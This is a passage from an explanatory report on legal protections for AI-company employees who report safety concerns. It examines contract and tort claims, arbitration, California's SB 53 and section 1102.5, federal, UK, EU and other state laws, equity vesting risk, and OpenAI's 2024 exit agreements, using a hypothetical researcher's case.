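The last route doesn't require a promise. Gordon Tameny worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield for 15 years. He alleged that the company had pressed him to make independent petrol stations cut their prices to a level it had chosen, and had fired him when he refused to take part in illegal price-fixing. The company recorded the reason as incompetence and unsatisfactory performance. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that an employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to make an employee commit a crime.

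This kind of claim is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. A signed at-will clause therefore does not defeat it, and the employee can seek punitive damages. She must prove that the company dismissed her for doing something that an important public policy protects. The policy must also benefit the public, not just her employer.

Foley failed this last test because the California Supreme Court decided that his warning about his supervisor served only the company's private interest. It contrasted him with people who refuse to commit crimes, report crimes to the authorities, or disclose other illegal, unethical or unsafe practices. The court's example of unsafe practices was hazardous working conditions, so the phrase may help Ruth less than it seems to. Later decisions also required the public policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation, so a company rule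 is not enough.

Ruth has a much better argument than Foley that her report served the public, because a biological weapon made with the model's help could kill people outside the company. But if the missing test appeared only in a voluntary safety document, her employer could say that no law required it. If the test was in the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, she could argue that she reported a breach of a statute meant to protect the public. This claim would be separate from SB 53's own ban on retaliation. She would be closer to Tameny's position if her manager dismissed her for refusing to sign a false checklist that the law required to be accurate. Tameny and Foley had both lost their jobs, so it is less clear that the same claim would help her challenge a poor rating.

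### What AIWI found in OpenAI's policy

When OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, it did not settle whether the policy was enforceable, according to a preliminary assessment that AIWI published two weeks later. AIWI had earlier compared the 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and checked it against data from the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convenes the group behind the international standard on whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. AIWI shared its findings with OpenAI and then compared the new policy with its 13 recommendations.

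AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of the 13, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The three critical improvements were a stronger role for the Compliance team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who report misconduct. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the findings, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. The score measures only the wording of the policy, and AIWI did not investigate how OpenAI had treated people who used it.

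AIWI found no language that made the promise binding beyond what statutes already require. It also found that OpenAI had not told employees that the promise might be voluntary, and had not given up its right to keep discussions with its lawyers confidential. If Ruth sued, the company might therefore be able to withhold what its lawyers said about her report before it dismissed her.

AIWI's general warning about internal policies is stricter than California law. In Guz's case, the court was willing to treat Bechtel's policies as contract terms even though they did not say they were binding and there was a disclaimer. But AIWI is right that employees should not depend on winning that argument. Ruth would find out whether the pledge bound her employer only after she had lost her job and paid for a legal fight. AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious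 concern, while they can still choose how to report it.

### Private arbitration

Ruth might never get to put the question to a judge. People who apply for a job at OpenAI accept its *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting the application. The agreement sends most disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator is usually an experienced employment lawyer or a retired judge, and their decision is final. The agreement covers claims about whistleblowing, retaliation, breach of contract and dismissal, but not claims that federal law keeps out of such agreements, including some under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud. Employees can still complain to government agencies.

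Some of the terms protect the employee. The arbitrator applies the same law as a court, can award the same remedies and must give written reasons. OpenAI pays the arbitrator's fees. But before the hearing, each side may question only three witnesses under oath, apart from experts, and may send only ten written questions unless the arbitrator allows more. If Ruth questioned her manager, the HR adviser and the Compliance investigator, she would have to rely on documents to show how her manager had treated her colleagues.

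Arbitration also makes it harder for employees to build on each other's cases. OpenAI's agreement bars them from combining their claims, and a decision in one employee's favour does not bind the company in a dispute with another. If Ruth persuaded an arbitrator that the pledge was part of her contract, a colleague would have to argue the point again. If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 accepted these terms, each would need a separate case. It could therefore be a long time before a public court decides whether an AI company's pledge binds it.

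OpenAI took much more care to make its arbitration agreement binding than it did with its anti-retaliation pledge. The agreement's opening lines describe it as a contract and state that no disclaimer in OpenAI's handbooks or policies prevents enforcement. OpenAI included no similar language in its Raising Concerns Policy. Its lawyers had good reason to address disclaimers in the arbitration agreement. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) cites a 2012 case in which a California court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because it was in a handbook that the employer had said was not a contract.

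The arbitration agreement does contain its own short promise not to retaliate against people who file claims with administrative agencies or use their rights under federal labour relations law. An OpenAI employee could argue that this is an express contract term, which would spare her from having to prove an implied one. But the promise would not cover an internal report like Ruth's.

### How a pledge can help without being enforceable

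A pledge can still protect Ruth even if she cannot sue on it. OpenAI tells managers that they could lose their jobs for retaliating, and at-will employment in California makes this threat easy to carry out. A manager annoyed by her report might hesitate to give her a bad rating. The threat is much weaker if senior executives had approved skipping the test, because the manager may expect them to take his side.

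The pledge could also be evidence in a claim based on something else, such as a whistleblower statute. If the company had promised to check investigators for conflicts of interest and then let Ruth's manager investigate her complaint, she could ask the arbitrator to infer that it was not treating her honestly. But she would still need another law that made her dismissal illegal, because an at-will employer is otherwise free to act inconsistently with what it has said.

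Disowning the pledge could also hurt the company's reputation. OpenAI says publicly that its policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". If its lawyers later argued that the policy gave Ruth no rights, she could quote that statement, and so could journalists and people deciding whether to work there. The arbitration agreement allows employees to disclose retaliation claims, so she could discuss hers in public as long as she didn't reveal trade secrets. In Guz's case the California Supreme Court noted that written policies can improve morale and give an employer an advantage in the labour market. A company could lose some of that advantage if applicants thought its promises were worthless. But if the company gives another reason for the dismissal, applicants may not know whom to believe.

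### Staff in the UK

At-will employment does not exist in the UK. An employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal. The employer must show that it had a potentially fair reason for the dismissal, such as misconduct, poor performance or redundancy. The tribunal then considers whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing the employee for that reason.

In December 2026 an employee in Great Britain normally needs two years' service to make this claim, but the requirement is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. If Ruth worked in London, her 18 months' service would be too short if the company dismissed her in December, but long enough in January. Whistleblower claims follow separate rules and require no minimum service.

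British employers can also say that their policies are not part of the employment contract, but a tribunal may still treat a company's failure to follow its own policy as a sign that it acted unreasonably. A pledge that gave Ruth no contractual rights could therefore be more useful to her in London than in San Francisco. UK law generally prevents an employer from using an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep an unfair-dismissal claim out of the tribunal.

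OpenAI's policy has special terms for the EU, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not for the UK. OpenAI says it leaves out a country when local law does not apply to the company or adds nothing to the policy. A London employee who read this might wrongly conclude that she had no more protection than a colleague in California.

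## Which laws protect an employee who reports a safety concern

If an arbitrator decided that the pledge was not part of Ruth's contract, she would need a law that made her dismissal illegal. No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, so her protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. The table compares the main laws and a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

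| Law | People covered | Concerns covered | Does an internal report count? | Who must prove what | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Yes, to a manager and some colleagues | Employee: the report contributed. Company: it would clearly have acted anyway | Court orders, legal fees, probably damages |
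| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | All employees | Breach of a law or regulation | Yes | As under SB 53, with a presumption for 90 days | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Several kinds of fraud, and breaches of SEC rules | Yes | As under SB 53 | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
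| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breach of federal law, security lapses, poor response to serious danger | Yes | As under SB 53 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Current and former employees, and many contractors | Breach of law, or serious danger to the public | Yes | Employee: the report caused the treatment | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
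| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders and helpers | Breach of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | Yes | Employee: a report and some harm. Company: a justified reason | Set by each country |

### The people and dangers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only "covered employees", the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death caused by a model that its developer can no longer control, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) if the theft leads to injury or loss of property.

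It is unclear how many of Ruth's colleagues qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, suggests that a court might include anyone who works on information security, because they protect the model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although they often test models for AI developers. A good lawyer might still get some of them covered, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

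The act also covers only "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue including that of their affiliates, must publish and follow a safety framework. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, so xAI is very probably a large developer now. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so an employee at another company may not know whether the act covers her employer.

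A covered employee can report that the company has broken the act. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

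The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directed with the model's help would not count, however much damage it did.

Ruth's concern is about biological weapons, so it is of the right type. But the empty folder suggests only that nobody ran the test that would have given her evidence of danger. She would be safer reporting that the company had broken its published framework, because then she would need reasonable cause to believe only that it had skipped a required test.

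SB 53's protection also depends on whom Ruth tells. It covers a report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer may have that power without being a covered employee, so a report to the officer alone might not be protected. Ruth can avoid this risk by copying her manager into the report.

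SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to any covered employee who uses it. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in a report. Ruth may use this channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her concern. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely reported a weakly supported suspicion could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager discovered her name and punished her.

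### Section 1102.5 and the burden of proof

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee in the state. It protects reports to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, as Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of a statute or regulation. The law still protects her if that belief turns out to be wrong, but it does not protect a report of a danger that she has no reasonable cause to believe involves such a breach.

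The section protects Ruth even if reporting skipped tests is part of her job. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. Her manager could not defend himself by arguing that he already knew about the empty folder. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub owner had fired a bartender who complained to him about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that the law protected her complaint even though he already knew he had not paid her.

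SB 53 broadened the protection this older law gives AI staff. The act made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports such a violation, including sales staff, whom SB 53's own definition of a covered employee leaves out.

Under Section 1102.6, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the treatment she is complaining about, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even if she had reported nothing.

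Wallen Lawson's case shows how much this helps. Lawson sold paint in large stores for the manufacturer PPG. He alleged that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back. He reported this twice through the company's anonymous ethics line and told the supervisor he would not take part. His performance scores fell, and PPG put him on an improvement plan and later fired him. A federal court rejected his claim under an older test, which required him to prove that poor performance was a pretext for firing him.

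In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that courts must use section 1102.6 instead. An employee can therefore win even if the company's criticism of her work is true. Suppose an arbitrator found that Ruth's report played some part in her dismissal, but thought there was a 60% chance the company would have dismissed her anyway for delivering work late. The company would lose under section 1102.6, which requires clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, meaning that this must be highly probable. A 60% chance would be enough under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something is more likely than not. SB 53 uses the same two steps as section 1102.6.

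California made the first step easier in SB 497, which took effect in January 2024. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation. The employer could rebut that presumption with evidence of another reason for the punishment, and Ruth would then have to prove the connection between her report and the punishment herself. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter that section 98.6 does not mention, so a report of a danger that breaks no law probably gets no presumption.

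A manager who waits until the next annual review to retaliate will usually be outside the 90 days. Ruth could still sue, but she would have to find evidence that he was retaliating for her report.

### Remedies in California

An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover lost pay, get her job back and have the employer pay her legal fees. The employer may also owe her a penalty of up to $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large developer. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. Damages and bad publicity are more serious threats.

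SB 53 is less clear about money, because it provides for legal fees but doesn't list the damages an employee can claim. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, interprets it as letting employees claim damages for any harm they suffer. The act also sets no deadline for suing, an omission that Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticised. California's general three-year limit for claims under a statute would probably apply. Ruth could avoid some of this uncertainty by suing under both laws, because SB 53 allows her to combine its remedies with others.

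The faster remedy under SB 53 is a temporary court order that applies while the case continues. A judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. In deciding what is fair, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order might keep Ruth in her job, with her shares still vesting, but it could not stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated misconduct.

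### One dismissal under three sets of rules

Suppose Ruth emails her manager about the empty folder on 1 March, and the company dismisses her on 31 March, saying she delivered evaluations late. These facts are the same in each version of the story.

In the first version, the test appears in the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, and Ruth is a covered employee. She has reported a breach of the act to someone with authority over her. If she shows that the email contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for lateness alone. It would then have to explain why it kept colleagues who also missed deadlines. She could ask a judge to restore her job while the case is pending.

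In the second version, a court reads "covered employee" narrowly and excludes Ruth. She loses her claim under SB 53 but little else, because section 1102.5 still protects her for reporting a breach of state law. The burden of proof is the same, and the presumption also applies because her dismissal came only 30 days after her email.

In the third version, the test appears only in a voluntary document, and skipping it breaks no law, so Section 1102.5 no longer protects her. SB 53 protects her only if she can show she had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, and the empty folder is weak evidence of that. If she fails, no California whistleblower statute stops the company from dismissing her, and she must rely on the uncertain contract claims.

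In the third version, Ruth could report a breach of law if the company had falsely announced to the public that it had completed the test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would help Ruth to check what the company had published about the test before she wrote her email.

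### When the state can enforce a pledge

A company's safety framework might include its promise not to retaliate. If so, dismissing Ruth for her report would breach the framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, 100 times the maximum under section 1102.5.

There is a good argument that such a pledge is part of the framework. The California Legislature defined a framework as technical and organisational protocols for dealing with catastrophic risks, and required it to describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. Protecting people who report breaches is an obvious practice of this kind. The company could reply that the pledge is a separate employment policy printed in the same document, but that reply would be weak if the company had presented the pledge as a way to make the framework work.

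The strength of the state's case also depends on which document contains the pledge. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the state would have a stronger case if the pledge also appeared in the company's separate compliance frameworks for SB 53. OpenAI's is in its Raising Concerns Policy, so the Attorney General would first have to show that the policy was part of OpenAI's framework.

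Only the Attorney General can bring this kind of case, and SB 53 does not give the employee a share of the penalty. Ruth could report the retaliation through the Attorney General's hotline, but she couldn't make the office act. Still, her report would be a new protected disclosure if she reasonably believed the company had broken its framework by punishing her.

A pledge in the framework would also be harder to abandon quietly, because a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

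### The argument over SB 53's narrow scope

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 restricted protection to employees in safety roles, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the change concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify.

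Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. AI companies feared that insiders would reveal trade secrets or involve them in unfair disputes, and Gandhi thought the risk would grow with the number of protected people. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it as a light-touch law. He also argued that its protection for reports of unsafe but legal practices was new. The newspaper pointed out that aviation, car and rail workers already had such protection.

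Protecting more employees under SB 53 would not have given them permission to publish trade secrets. The law protects disclosures to officials and inside the company, not to journalists, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Its reasonable-cause requirement already excludes many unfair complaints. LawAI gives a better argument than trade secrets for protecting only a narrow group, which is that safety staff are the people most likely to understand the risks they report. But an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice something wrong.

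SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a foreseeable catastrophe before it happens, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. Wiener was right when he told the San Francisco Public Press that protection applied before or after harm. The newspaper overstated the act's limits when it described most reports as protected only after someone had been hurt. It reasoned that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but those incidents help to define which employees the act covers, not what a covered employee may report.

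Rosenberg's complaint about the threshold is stronger. An employee who thinks a model could kill 20 people gets no protection for reporting it unless the company is also breaking a law. Even for a larger danger, she may have no sensible way to estimate the number of deaths. Wiener's best defence is probably political. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, and another veto would have left employees without the new protections. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which may give some idea of whether people dare to use the law.

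### Federal law and companies that go public

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report shareholder, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of SEC rules. Reports to a supervisor are protected too. The employee must file a complaint with the US Department of Labor within 180 days, and the employer cannot use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep the case out of court.

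A skipped safety test is not automatically fraud, so Ruth would need to reasonably believe that the company had deceived investors, for example by telling them it had tested every model before release. Her report should mention what the company told investors, because a report that discusses only biological weapons may not show that she believed she was reporting fraud.

Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two-step burden of proof as California. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, an analyst, said that the bank had dismissed him after he complained of pressure to skew his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not had to find that the bank intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that employees need to show only that their report contributed to the employer's decision,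 not that a manager was hostile or meant to retaliate. In 2025 the appeals court set aside the verdict again because of how the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

The protection starts when a company's shares are registered with the SEC or the company has to file regular reports there. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, according to Fortune, but that filing alone does not trigger the whistleblower provision. An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI can check the SEC's website for her company's annual and quarterly reports, and an xAI employee can check for reports from its owner, SpaceX.

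*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

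The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies, including double back pay, but is much less useful to someone who reports only to her employer. Paul Somers told senior managers at a data-centre company about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation therefore did not cover him. To be protected, Ruth would have to go to the SEC before the company punished her, and her concern would have to involve securities law. Dodd-Frank can apply at private companies too, since they can also deceive people who buy their shares.

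### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill, would protect workers who report a safety concern without requiring them to present it as fraud. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties, and it would protect reports made to a supervisor.

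Under the bill, an employee would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs. The bill would also prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force employees into arbitration, so OpenAI's arbitration agreement could not keep such a claim from a jury.

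Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. With those words in place, Ruth would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly. Her employer could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a second review, as evidence that it had acted properly. This criticism is persuasive, although the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong.

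They also point out that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. Ruth's report that the company had ignored its SB 53 framework might therefore receive no federal protection unless she could also describe a serious danger. Outside evaluators would be vulnerable too, because a researcher whose organisation tests a developer's model without pay is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also add a 90-day presumption of retaliation, protection against threats to an employee's visa, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

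The bill's deadlines are another weakness. An employee has up to six years to bring a court case, but she must first complain to the Department of Labor within 90 days, under rules taken from an aviation whistleblower law. Unless Congress changes this, an employee who waited four months would probably lose her claim.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. That September, a coalition told Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that whistleblower protections deserved attention, but left them off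 its list of minimum requirements. If the proposal has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Congress could also weaken the protection that Californians already have. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to suspend state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override them too. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law. But it protects reports of illegal conduct, and without SB 53 a company might be able to ignore its own framework legally. An employee who reported a skipped test could then lose her protection even if Section 1102.5 stayed the same.

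### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the state relies on an existing law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect whistleblowers. That section protects employees who report either a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. If Ruth worked in New York, she could report a danger to 20 people without showing that anyone had broken a rule, and so could many contractors. But she would have to prove that her report caused her dismissal, whereas California places a heavy burden of proof on the employer. She would also usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public authority.

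Illinois has a similar combination. Its AI safety law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report breaches of state law to a supervisor or a public body. Since January 2025, the general act has also covered reports based on a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could therefore protect an employee who reports a breach of SB 315 or a serious danger that SB 315 does not address.

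In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders who report a breach, people who help them report it, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. Whistleblowers may report inside the company or directly to a public authority. They may also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

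The burden of proof favors employees more than California's does. If Ruth worked in Dublin, she would have to show that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm. The court would then presume retaliation, without California's 90-day limit, and the company would have to prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, so a missing biological-weapons test could well breach the Act. Breaking a voluntary company promise would not by itself be a breach.

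UK law, which is separate from the directive, protects a worker who tells her employer something that she reasonably believes shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. She must also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation for a dismissal, but only if the report was the main reason for it. In London, the company could therefore win by showing that Ruth's lateness mattered more than her report in its decision to dismiss her. That defence would not be enough in California.

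## Vesting, tender offers and what a dismissed employee loses

Any of these legal claims could take a year or more to resolve, but Ruth's shares would stop vesting on the day the company dismissed her. At a fast-growing AI developer, the unvested shares she loses can be worth far more than her salary. How much she loses depends on how long she has worked there, how the share price has changed, and whether the company lets former staff sell the shares they keep.

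### From grant to sale

Suppose Ruth received a grant worth $4 million when she joined, which was 40,000 shares at $100 each. The number of shares stays fixed when the price changes, and they vest evenly over 48 months, at about 833 a month.

| Stage | Who controls it | What dismissal does |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting of the first grant | The grant agreement sets the schedule, but the company decides whether she stays employed | She loses every unvested share |
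| Further yearly grants | Managers and the company, usually after a performance review | She gets no more grants and loses the unvested part of earlier ones |
| Tender offer | The company decides whether to hold one, who may sell and how much | She keeps her vested shares but may wait longer or sell less |
| Lock-up after a stock-market listing | Shareholders agree to it with the company and its banks | She usually has to wait, like other holders |
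| Ordinary trading | Ruth, within insider-trading law | Nothing more |

Many companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. With a 12-month cliff, someone dismissed in month 11 would lose about $917,000 in shares that would already have vested on an even schedule, even if the share price had not risen. An employee who noticed a problem in month 11 would have a strong reason to wait a few weeks before mentioning it.

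OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in 2025 and abolished it for new staff that December, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company wanted newcomers to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. It probably had ambitious projects in mind rather than safety reports, but the change also helps new employees who need to report a safety concern. It doesn't help Ruth, who passed any cliff long ago and still has 30 months of vesting left.

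An employee who stays may always have some unvested equity, because she receives further grants each year and each has its own vesting schedule. The company has wide discretion over the size of these grants, which usually depends partly on her performance rating.

Vested shares can also come with conditions. Some private companies add a second condition, so that shares fully belong to the employee only after a listing or takeover. Others grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and an employee who leaves may have only 90 days to find the money to buy them. Some equity plans also cancel even vested options if the company dismisses the holder for cause, meaning for serious misconduct or another reason the plan defines. An employee should read her grant agreement before reporting a concern, because the company will apply those terms if it dismisses her.

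### The cost of a 10% risk

By month 18, 37.5% of Ruth's grant has vested, and the share price has tripled to $300. Her 15,000 vested shares are worth $4.5 million and her 25,000 unvested shares are worth $7.5 million. If reporting the missing test adds 10 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $750,000, before counting any lost salary. At the original share price, the same risk would have cost her $250,000.

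The $750,000 estimate holds if Ruth would otherwise stay for the remaining 30 months and no new employer would replace the shares. If she planned to leave in a year anyway, dismissal would cost her $3 million in shares, and at a 10% risk the expected cost would be $300,000. If another developer hired her after six months and paid her $1 million a year in shares, she would recover $2 million over the remaining two years, and the expected cost would be $550,000. The share price could also fall.

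But Ruth will lose either nothing or $7.5 million, not the average. If she has few other savings, she could reasonably consider a 10% chance of losing $7.5 million worse than a certain loss of $750,000. She may also have no idea whether the real risk is 2% or 30%. If she believed that a pledge cut the extra risk from 10% to 2%, her expected loss would fall by $600,000.

A colleague who joined last month with a grant worth $4 million at today's price could lose about $4 million. Someone who joined five years ago has vested all of her first grant and may already have sold part of it, so only her later grants are at risk. Employees who joined shortly before the price rose sharply often have the most to lose.

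The company's incentives are much weaker. When it dismisses Ruth, it recovers her unvested shares and can grant them to someone else, but a large developer is unlikely to dismiss a good engineer just to save $7.5 million, since it would have to pay her replacement. The legal penalties are also small by comparison. Ruth vests $250,000 in shares every month, so the maximum penalty of $10,000 under section 1102.5 equals a little over one day of her vesting.

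### OpenAI's exit papers

Ruth has already earned her $4.5 million in vested shares, so she should keep them if she is dismissed. Until May 2024, OpenAI's staff could not rely on keeping theirs. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

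The exit papers also put departing employees under time pressure. In a termination letter that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's follow-up report, OpenAI gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, its term for equity. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. In Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), an employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

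Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to stay free to warn the public. Because he resigned, his case is not an example of punishment for an internal report. But a dismissed employee would have received the same kind of papers, possibly with no new job and with more reason to criticise the company.

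Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a post the day after Piper's first article. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Business Insider noted that his signature was on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the termination letter. He admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

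Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former employee who had moved to Anthropic, accused him in a 2025 court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew. Which of them is right hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a pledge, because either the chief executive knew that the company was threatening its former staff, or the company did so for about five years without him noticing.

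OpenAI may well be right that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The threat to do so could still have worked, because an employee who signed and kept quiet gave the company no reason to carry it out, and there is no way to count the criticisms that former staff withheld.

According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May 2024 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could therefore keep both his equity and his freedom to speak. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that the company released former staff from the clauses they had already signed, except where the promise was mutual. A former employee whom OpenAI had promised not to criticise in return might therefore still have to keep quiet.

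OpenAI changed course within a week of Piper's first article, without an order from a court or regulator. Kokotajlo had been willing to lose his money, and other insiders to leak documents. An employee whose complaint attracted no press coverage could not expect such a quick result.

### The complaint to the SEC

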